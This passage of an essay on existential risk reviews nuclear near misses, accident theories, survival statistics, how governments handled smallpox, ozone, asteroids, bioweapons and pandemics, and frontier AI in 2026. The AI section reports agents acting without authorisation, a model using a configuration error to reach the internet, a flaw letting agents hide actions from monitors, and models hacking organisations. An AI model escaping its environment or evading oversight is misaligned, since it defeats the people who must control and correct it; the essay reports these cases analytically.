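### Luck or safeguards

Patricia Lewis and colleagues reviewed 13 such cases in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House. They found that individual judgement, sometimes against protocol, had repeatedly prevented disaster, and that luck had played a part. Other Chatham House case studies, on the alarms of 1983 and 1995, also stress how much depends on people as gatekeepers. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, who examined 37 episodes in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017), disagrees and credits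 the absence of nuclear war to prudent leaders and effective controls.

Both sides agree that people kept the alarms from escalating, but they disagree about whether others in the same posts would have done the same. In 1979, officers at several command posts independently noticed that the sensors contradicted the display. Replacing any one officer would probably not have changed the outcome, which supports Tertrais's view. The B-59 incident fits Lewis and colleagues' view better, because the outcome may have depended on which officer was aboard and who was standing on a stairway. The 1983 alarm partly supports both views, since Petrov's judgement mattered but others would have checked it.

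American officials and auditors disagreed in much the same way. Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no sense been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Congress's auditors, the GAO, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Four years later, the GAO told Congress that American forces had come uncomfortably close to reacting prematurely.

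Safeguards that work in quiet times may also fail together in a crisis. Suppose a false alarm must pass three checks before it leads to a launch, and each check fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one alarm in a thousand gets through. Now suppose one alarm in twenty comes during a crisis, when frightened officers make each check fail half the time. One in eight of those alarms gets through, which raises the overall rate to about one in 140. These invented numbers illustrate why a good record in quiet times may be weak evidence of how safeguards would perform in a crisis.

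Precautions can add to this danger. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert in response. According to the National Security Archive, one official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### Two theories of accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the record of American nuclear forces to compare two theories of accidents.

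In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions mean that faults can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. Tight coupling means that each step follows so quickly from the last that operators have little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads. A nuclear warning system may be both complex and tightly coupled.

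High reliability theory comes largely from researchers at Berkeley who studied organisations with very good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Sagan also counts Wildavsky among its supporters, who believe that good design and management can make even a dangerous system extremely safe.

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | Leaders can put it first | It competes with other goals, such as readiness to strike |
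| Backup systems | They make up for parts that fail | They add complexity and can cause new failures |
| Training and culture | They prepare operators to respond well on their own | They can't prepare operators for failures nobody imagined |
| Learning | Staff learn from errors and rehearsals | Blame and secrecy prevent much of it |

The 1979 false alarm supports high reliability theory's claim that backups improve safety, because independent sensors showed that there was no attack. But Sagan also found backups that created danger. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its warning radar in Greenland so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a fault. In 1968 one of these bombers, carrying hydrogen bombs, crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, the result would have looked much like the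 start of a war.

The record on learning is also mixed. NORAD made real improvements, but each came only after the failure it addressed. After the 1979 alarm, it moved software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million. Seven months later, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing zeros with twos in messages that stated how many missiles were attacking. As Hart and Goldwater explain, NORAD staff could not see what their computers were sending to other command posts, so engineers then added a display.

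According to the National Security Archive, Soviet submarine commanders left the B-59 incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962 and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. This and the attempt to blame Petrov closely fit normal accident theory. They also weaken the hope that near misses can replace experience of a catastrophe, because people can learn only from near misses that someone reports.

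Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explains the nuclear record better. But he doesn't show how often a fatal accident would happen, and a theory that predicts an eventual accident is compatible with a century without one.

### What 77 years without nuclear war can prove

Statisticians can estimate an upper limit for the risk of an event that has never happened. Let $p$ be the annual chance of nuclear war, and suppose that it is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. The chance of getting through the 77 years from 1949 to 2026 without a war is then $(1-p)^{77}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

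$$p \approx \frac{3}{77} \approx 3.9\%$$

Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, a peace this long would have had less than a one in twenty chance if the true risk had been above about 3.9% a year.

Laplace's rule gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It starts by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after $n$ years without a war it puts the chance of one in the next year at

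$$\frac{1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{79} \approx 1.3\%$$

That starting point is questionable because it implies that people in 1949 should have put the probability of a nuclear war within a year at 50%. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, halves the estimate to about 0.6%.

A steady 1% annual risk of nuclear war would mean a 63% chance of one over a century, while a 0.1% annual risk would mean about a 10% chance. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is only weak evidence for the lower figure, because it would be about twice as likely at 0.1% a year (93%) as at 1% (46%).

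Neither assumption is realistic. The risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995, and a crisis in one year makes another more likely in the next. Arsenals, alliances and the number of nuclear states have all changed, so even a precise estimate of the average risk since 1949 might be wrong for the next decade.

Analysts can get more out of the record by dividing the path to war into steps. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of war from a confrontation like the Cuban crisis. He counted three events in fifty years that might have started one, or 6% a year, and one of the three did. He then guessed that such a crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying gives

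$$0.06 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 0.5) \times (0.1 \text{ to } 0.5) = 0.0002 \text{ to } 0.005$$

or 0.02% to 0.5% a year. If the risk stayed constant, this would mean a 2% to 39% chance over a century. The model leaves out other routes to war, including false alarms in peacetime. Its first two numbers come from a handful of events and the last two from Hellman's judgement. If Tertrais is right about safeguards, those two should be near the bottom of their ranges or below.

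### The selection effect

These calculations treat the absence of nuclear war as ordinary data, but nobody would be alive to do them if a nuclear war had killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that this makes survivors underestimate the danger of events that could have wiped them out.

Suppose that a catastrophe has a chance $P$ of happening in some period, and that it kills all observers with probability $Q$ if it does. Imagine 1,000 planets with $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.9$. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them and leaves observers on only 50. Observers therefore remain on 550 planets, and just 9% of these planets have the catastrophe in their history. If the survivors took this as the risk, they would underestimate it by a factor of

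$$\frac{1-PQ}{1-Q} = 5.5$$

As $Q$ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit, because no survivor ever finds the catastrophe in the historical record.

Others reply that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Teruji Thomas develops an objection of this kind in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denying that the selection effect biases estimates of catastrophic risk.

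The disagreement is over what to take for granted. Before the period begins, the chance that observers will survive and find no catastrophe in their past is $1-P$, whatever $Q$ is. People who count their survival as something they have learned can therefore use the record in the ordinary way, and a clean record favours a low risk. If they take their survival as given, the chance of a clean record is

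$$\frac{1-P}{1-PQ}$$

When $Q$ is 1, this equals 1 whatever the risk is, so a clean record tells them nothing.

For nuclear war the choice makes little difference, because $Q$ is probably small. With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, the chance of a clean record is 50% on the first view and about 53% on the second. Most nuclear wars would have left survivors to record them, so their absence is real evidence, although 77 years is too short for it to be strong. The selection effect matters much more for dangers that would kill everyone.

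### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

A nuclear war could kill billions of people without ending humanity or its prospects. Many countries would not be targets, and Bostrom expects survivors would eventually rebuild. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear war was about fifty times more likely to kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 than to cause extinction, though that comparison does not cover permanent collapse.

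Even if few nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk could still be too high. If there were a 63% chance of a major nuclear war each century, and one such war in fifty caused extinction, nuclear war alone would pose an extinction risk of over 1% per century. That is more than a hundred times the highest risk per century that would still give humanity a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries.

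The record also shows how trained officials behave when they believe that millions of lives depend on them, which experiments can't reproduce. So far they have prevented a war between two nuclear-armed states from going nuclear, without an earlier one to learn from. But they had advantages that may be missing for other threats. Few people could order a launch, and each side expected terrible retaliation. In three of the four episodes, people could also check the warning against other evidence within minutes, whereas someone who releases an engineered virus by mistake may not find out for weeks.

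## How governments and institutions have handled rare and irreversible dangers

An officer who sees a missile warning has minutes to decide. Governments have years to act on most other dangers, but they must spend money or give something up before anyone is sure that it's necessary. Their record is very uneven. Countries eradicated smallpox and stopped making most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

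The difference depends partly on whether decision-makers could see the danger, whether prevention cost little compared with the harm, whether anyone could gain by breaking the agreement while others kept it, and whether outsiders could check compliance. It also matters whether people acted before serious harm or only after it.

### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Smallpox was a common disease that did not threaten humanity's survival. It was still killing about two million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967. The rash made cases easy to find, the virus had no animal host, and a single dose of vaccine protected people for years. Health workers learned to trace and vaccinate the people around each case, which worked better than trying to vaccinate everyone. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977.

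The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million, and ending vaccination then saved the world more than $1 billion a year. Countries gained little by refusing to take part, since they would keep the disease. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to help poor ones, because they couldn't safely stop vaccinating their own citizens while the virus survived anywhere. WHO teams checked each country before certifying that it was free of smallpox.

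Ozone depletion resembles existential risk in that scientists predicted the damage before anyone had measured it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, destroying the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but a worldwide agreement made little progress until 1985, when British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring. States signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had established that chlorine caused the loss, and later tightened it several times.

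The American Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had taken part, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, so the United States stood to gain whatever the others did. To draw in countries with less to gain, the protocol combined restrictions on trade with non-members and a fund that paid poor members' costs, and every country eventually joined.

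Scientists can also detect violations from air samples. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if manufacturers had happened to choose bromine compounds, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

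### Asteroids

A very large asteroid could cause an existential catastrophe, and people have done a good deal to prevent one without first suffering a disaster. They did see a harmless demonstration in 1994, when fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left marks as big as the Earth. In 1998, NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within a decade, and it met that goal a few years late.

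Ord puts the average chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across will hit the Earth at 1 in 6,000 per century. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and know that none of those will hit in the next hundred years. The remaining 5% leave a risk of about 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, though observation alone couldn't stop an asteroid that was on course to hit.

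Conditions are favourable for finding dangerous asteroids. Surveys cost little, nobody benefits from leaving an asteroid undiscovered, and any competent observatory can check the results. Even so, progress slowed once astronomers had found most of the largest ones. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half.

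The alert over asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By the end of January 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a formal notice. The estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week.

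As astronomers gather more observations, the estimated chance of an asteroid impact often rises before it falls. Early observations only narrow the asteroid's future position to a long strip of space. If the Earth covers a hundredth of that strip, the chance of impact is roughly 1%. Better observations might cut the strip to a third of its length with the Earth still inside it, which raises the chance to 3%. Further observations then usually rule out an impact. Officials who understand this can keep watching without panicking, though a public that has seen several such alarms may start to ignore them.

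### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined, but it has no inspectors. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't want cheaper weapons of mass destruction to spread.

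The Soviet Union was one of the three states entrusted with the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories that worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox. At its height, the whole Soviet programme employed perhaps 60,000 people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and later wrote that the military had kept tonnes of smallpox virus ready for use. If he was right, Soviet leaders saw the eradication of smallpox as a military opportunity, because it would leave a generation abroad unvaccinated.

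In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some leading Western scientists found this plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, later took a team to the city. They reported in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day. It had taken 15 years to settle the cause of the outbreak, even with dozens of bodies as evidence.

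States only had to refrain from building biological weapons to prevent this danger. The Biological Weapons Convention failed because leaders thought a secret programme would give them an advantage and nobody could check for one. Without inspections, states that complied also couldn't prove it. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former sites in 1991. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats.

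### Preparedness before COVID-19

Governments had plenty of warning about pandemics. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the WHO and the World Bank, warned in September 2019 that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill tens of millions of people. The WHO later estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

Preparing would have cost very little by comparison, but neglecting it saved money immediately, while the benefits of preparing were uncertain. US officials used much of the national stock of protective masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replenished it. Britain had prepared carefully for an influenza pandemic. Its official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic, and that ministers and officials had not challenged one another enough to notice.

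Preparedness is also hard to check from outside. The Global Health Security Index scores countries on their laws, laboratories and plans, but it can't be used to predict how leaders will use them. In October 2019 it ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then had high death rates in the Covid-19 pandemic. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age and for deaths that governments had missed, but that the United States did much worse than expected from its score.

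South Korea did better at first because it had learned from a recent failure. In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, killed 38 people there and embarrassed the government, which then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. The country was testing on a large scale within weeks of its first COVID-19 case. Learning from the earlier outbreak was sensible, but this kind of trial and error can't work for an existential catastrophe.

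### What the comparison can support

| Case | Was the danger visible? | Was prevention cheap? | Could anyone gain by defecting? | Could outsiders check? | Main action before serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Ozone layer | Predicted, then measured | Yes | Some producers could | Yes | Partly |
| Large asteroids | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes, in leaders' eyes | No | Yes, but one major power cheated |
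| Pandemics before COVID-19 | Yes, from experts' warnings | Yes | Yes, by saving money | Poorly | Too little |

Prevention was cheap in all five cases, so low cost can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. In the successful cases, participants had little to gain from defecting or could be punished for it, and outsiders could check the results. This pattern is consistent with the experiments on groups, but five famous cases can't establish it. Smallpox, ozone and asteroids had nearly all the advantages at once, so we can't tell which ones mattered most. Hindsight may also lead us to call a danger "visible" because we know that people dealt with it.

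Most of these dangers were not existential. Smallpox killed people for centuries without threatening the survival of the species, and COVID-19 did not threaten it either. Only the asteroid surveys clearly reduced an existential risk, and that risk was already tiny. We can learn something from the comparison about which conditions favour cooperation, but very little about how often governments would respond to a serious existential danger in time.

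### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians who neglect preparation may be responding to voters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this using the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It combined votes in more than 3,000 counties with records of damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes, and of federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief spending was mostly direct payments after a disaster, for instance to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood defences and emergency planning.

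For county $c$ at election $t$, their basic model of the share of the vote that went to the president's party was

$$V_{ct} = \alpha + \gamma_c + \eta_t + \beta_1 D_{ct} + \beta_2 R_{ct} + \beta_3 P_{ct} + \beta_4 V_{c,t-1} + u_{ct}$$

where $D$ is disaster damage, $R$ is relief spending and $P$ is preparedness spending, all over the three years before the election and on a logarithmic scale per person. The term $\gamma_c$ removes lasting differences between counties, such as a strong Republican tradition, and $\eta_t$ removes whatever affected the whole country in that election. What remains is whether the president's party did unusually well in a county that had received unusually large amounts of money.

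Voters rewarded relief spending but, on average, didn't respond to preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra re-estimated the effect of preparedness spending, leaving out each election in turn. The estimates ranged from −0.189 to 0.007, with standard errors of about 0.1, so none was clearly different from zero.

They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. To do this, they compared damage in each county with what the government had spent there over the previous two election cycles. After accounting for earlier damage and relief, 1% more preparedness spending went with roughly 0.1% less damage. That is a large return because damage averaged $16.5 billion a year and preparedness spending only $195 million. Roughly, 1% of the spending is $2 million, while 0.1% of the damage is $17 million. But officials don't distribute this money at random, and if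 the counties that received it also had stricter building codes, for example, the estimate would be too high.

Over the same period the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times as much as on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, while preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly for responding to terrorism.

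Later work has challenged the usual interpretation of these results, that voters don't care about prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not preferences. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrust the government also wanted prevention to come first.

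People held these views fairly firmly. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among those who read only arguments for it and 0.72 among those who also read arguments for relief. Respondents also preferred hypothetical governors who had increased spending on prevention. Because survey answers commit respondents to nothing, Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed about as often as other measures. Ballot results are better evidence than survey answers, though campaigners probably avoid proposing measures they expect to lose.

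The two findings are compatible if voters like prevention but don't notice when a government pays for it. Families remember getting a cheque after a flood, but they can't see a flood that a stronger levee prevented. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster. Gilens and colleagues add that people in the same research who learned what their state was spending wanted it to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief.

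If this explanation is right, better publicity could correct some of the neglect of ordinary disasters, but it would help less with existential risk. Voters can compare a flooded town with a protected one nearby. They have no second planet to compare with ours, so even a government that prevented an extinction might never know it had.

### Bodies that speak for future people

Some parliaments have tried to correct short-sightedness by creating bodies to consider future generations. Four of these bodies differ in their power to obstruct a government.

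The Welsh parliament passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015. It requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to advise and monitor them. The commissioner can review how a public body makes decisions and publish recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has a good reason not to. The commissioner can't veto decisions. The best-known test came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. The first minister also cited the motorway's cost, well over £1 billion, so we can't tell how much Howe's opposition mattered. In 2025 the auditor general for Wales concluded that the law wasn't yet driving the wide change that was intended.

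Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members study long-term trends and respond to a report on the future that each government must write, but they seldom deal with legislation. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found that the committee had brought long-term subjects into parliament but had little direct influence on laws. Finland's best-known success in preparing for disaster came from its National Emergency Supply Agency, which had stocks of medical equipment that many neighbouring countries lacked when COVID-19 arrived. A levy on energy funds the agency, so it doesn't have to compete with hospitals and schools in every budget. Finns also had a concrete reason to build up stocks, since they had fought the Soviet Union twice in the 1940s.

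The other two bodies had more power but didn't last. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commission could demand information from ministries and could delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. Members of parliament came to resent this. They didn't appoint a new commissioner when the first one's term ended in 2006, and they abolished the post in 2010. In 2008, Hungary elected an ombudsman for future generations who could investigate complaints and take part in lawsuits over environmental damage. In 2012, after a change of government and a new constitution, parliament reduced the post to a deputy within a general human rights office.

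The bodies that could obstruct governments lost their power within a few years, while those that mostly give advice have survived. Four countries are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary's new government weakened many other independent institutions at the same time. Still, we should expect this pattern if a majority of today's politicians can abolish any body that obstructs them. Nobody has measured whether any of the four bodies changed a country's long-term decisions overall, and none was set up mainly to deal with existential risk. Protecting such a body from abolition would make it stronger, but would also make its mistakes harder to correct.

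### Mirror life

Scientists have recently tried to prevent the danger of mirror bacteria about a decade before anyone could create them. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might spread unchecked.

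Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice a mirror-image bacterium. Viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria, would have a similar problem. The bacterium would need food, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and engineers could give it the ability to use others. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and plants with no immunity to it. The paper estimated that making one would take at least ten years, and recommended that nobody try and that funders refuse to pay for it.

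Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up that work. Scientists, funders and officials held further meetings in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. The main dispute now is over which research to restrict. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and nobody proposes to ban them. But a mirror ribosome, which would assemble such proteins, would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

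Researchers gave up work on mirror cells before any harm occurred, which counts against the view that people can respond only to dangers they have already experienced. Giving it up was fairly easy, because few laboratories could do the work, no company depended on it, and the researchers had other projects. The restraint is voluntary and would be much harder to keep up if a mirror cell became cheap to make or clearly profitable.

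### Frontier AI in 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have much more to lose by holding back, because one that slows down may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. Anthropic, one of these companies, raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

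Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As with other public goods, a company that paused alone would bear the whole burden.

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, each time after its AI agents had acted without authorisation. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the first pause affected part of its training and lasted two weeks. The second began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the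 flaws they found. Training started again on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Each of these pauses followed an incident. They were useful, and OpenAI could learn from them because the incidents did limited damage. But others kept finding problems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

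Pressure for broader restraint grew over the same months. Employees of the leading companies called for slower development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for it in an essay in September. On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies and President Trump signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face bad publicity but no legal penalty.

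On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces his explanation that the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would halve a three-month lead over a rival.

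This is closer to restraint before harm than anything OpenAI had done, but Anthropic also had recent failures to learn from, even if none directly caused the delay. KTVU reports that the company had disclosed in July that its own models had hacked three organisations.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and attributes the shorter period to competition. In other words, Anthropic was willing to wait longer if everyone else had to as well, like many players in the collective-risk game.

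The delay is difficult to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see training begin. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because its share-sale prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The post also notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the delay didn't stop it from selling improved products.

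It is also unclear whether the delay improved safety much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run waits, and then make up most of the lost time. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day rule for long enough, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every company would delay it by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The estimates also measure only time. UNN reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems during the delay, which may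 have made the company safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

OpenAI's leaders made their own proposals the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with proof that safeguards are adequate before companies pass each one. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Both companies were therefore asking for a way to check on others, which the biological weapons treaty lacked.

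Amodei proposed that Congress require independent testing, place outside evaluators inside every leading company and let the government block dangerous training. These were still proposals in early December 2026. If they became law, American companies would have much less to gain by defecting, because the same rules would bind their domestic rivals. The rules would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If Lifland is right, the United States can't slow down long enough without losing its lead, unless China agrees to slow down too and each government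 can check what the other is doing.

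## Arguments about handing protection to a successor

An authority above the American and Chinese governments could order both to slow AI development, and could inspect their laboratories and punish cheating. Some writers on existential risk have considered creating such an authority, or building an AI system to do a similar job.

### A single authority for the world

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a single top-level authority that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major matters such as taxation. Bostrom thinks the world may end up with one. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere follow and enforce. A singleton need not manage daily life. Bostrom imagines a machine that people hardly notice because it only enforces a few background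 conditions, such as security.

All singletons can solve global coordination problems. An agency that can overrule two states in an arms race can forbid the race even if neither state becomes wiser or more generous. In this respect, a singleton requires less of people than moral enhancement does.

Bostrom's remedies for a "black ball" technology follow the same reasoning. Global governance would restrain states, and preventive policing would stop individuals before they acted. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's economic output.

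The policing would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be lost. If the software also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, there would be 800,000 false suspects, or a hundred for every real one. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every guilty one.

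Neither domestic surveillance nor a world authority is enough for every danger. Domestic surveillance does little to prevent war between states and could make it worse, because governments with tight control over their citizens are better at taxing and conscripting them. A world authority without surveillance couldn't stop a lone attacker. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, both would be necessary, and a state that protected its citizens' privacy by refusing to monitor them would endanger everyone else.

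Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, but he doubts that the world can safely wait until a threat is obvious. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposes a machine that would protect humanity for a limited time. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work and helping to end disease and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing these goals and from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

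The AI Nanny is meant to delay the Singularity, the point at which vastly superhuman AI transforms the world, until people know how to make it go well. Goertzel's later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology in practice, that it gives small groups ever more destructive power, and that humans will become less able to monitor it. He also thinks a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable. He claims that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to bring about a good Singularity.

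That last claim is the most doubtful. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that making a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a much more powerful AI friendly to humans. This seems only partly right to me, because a system that doesn't redesign itself avoids the hard problem of keeping its goals intact through a redesign.

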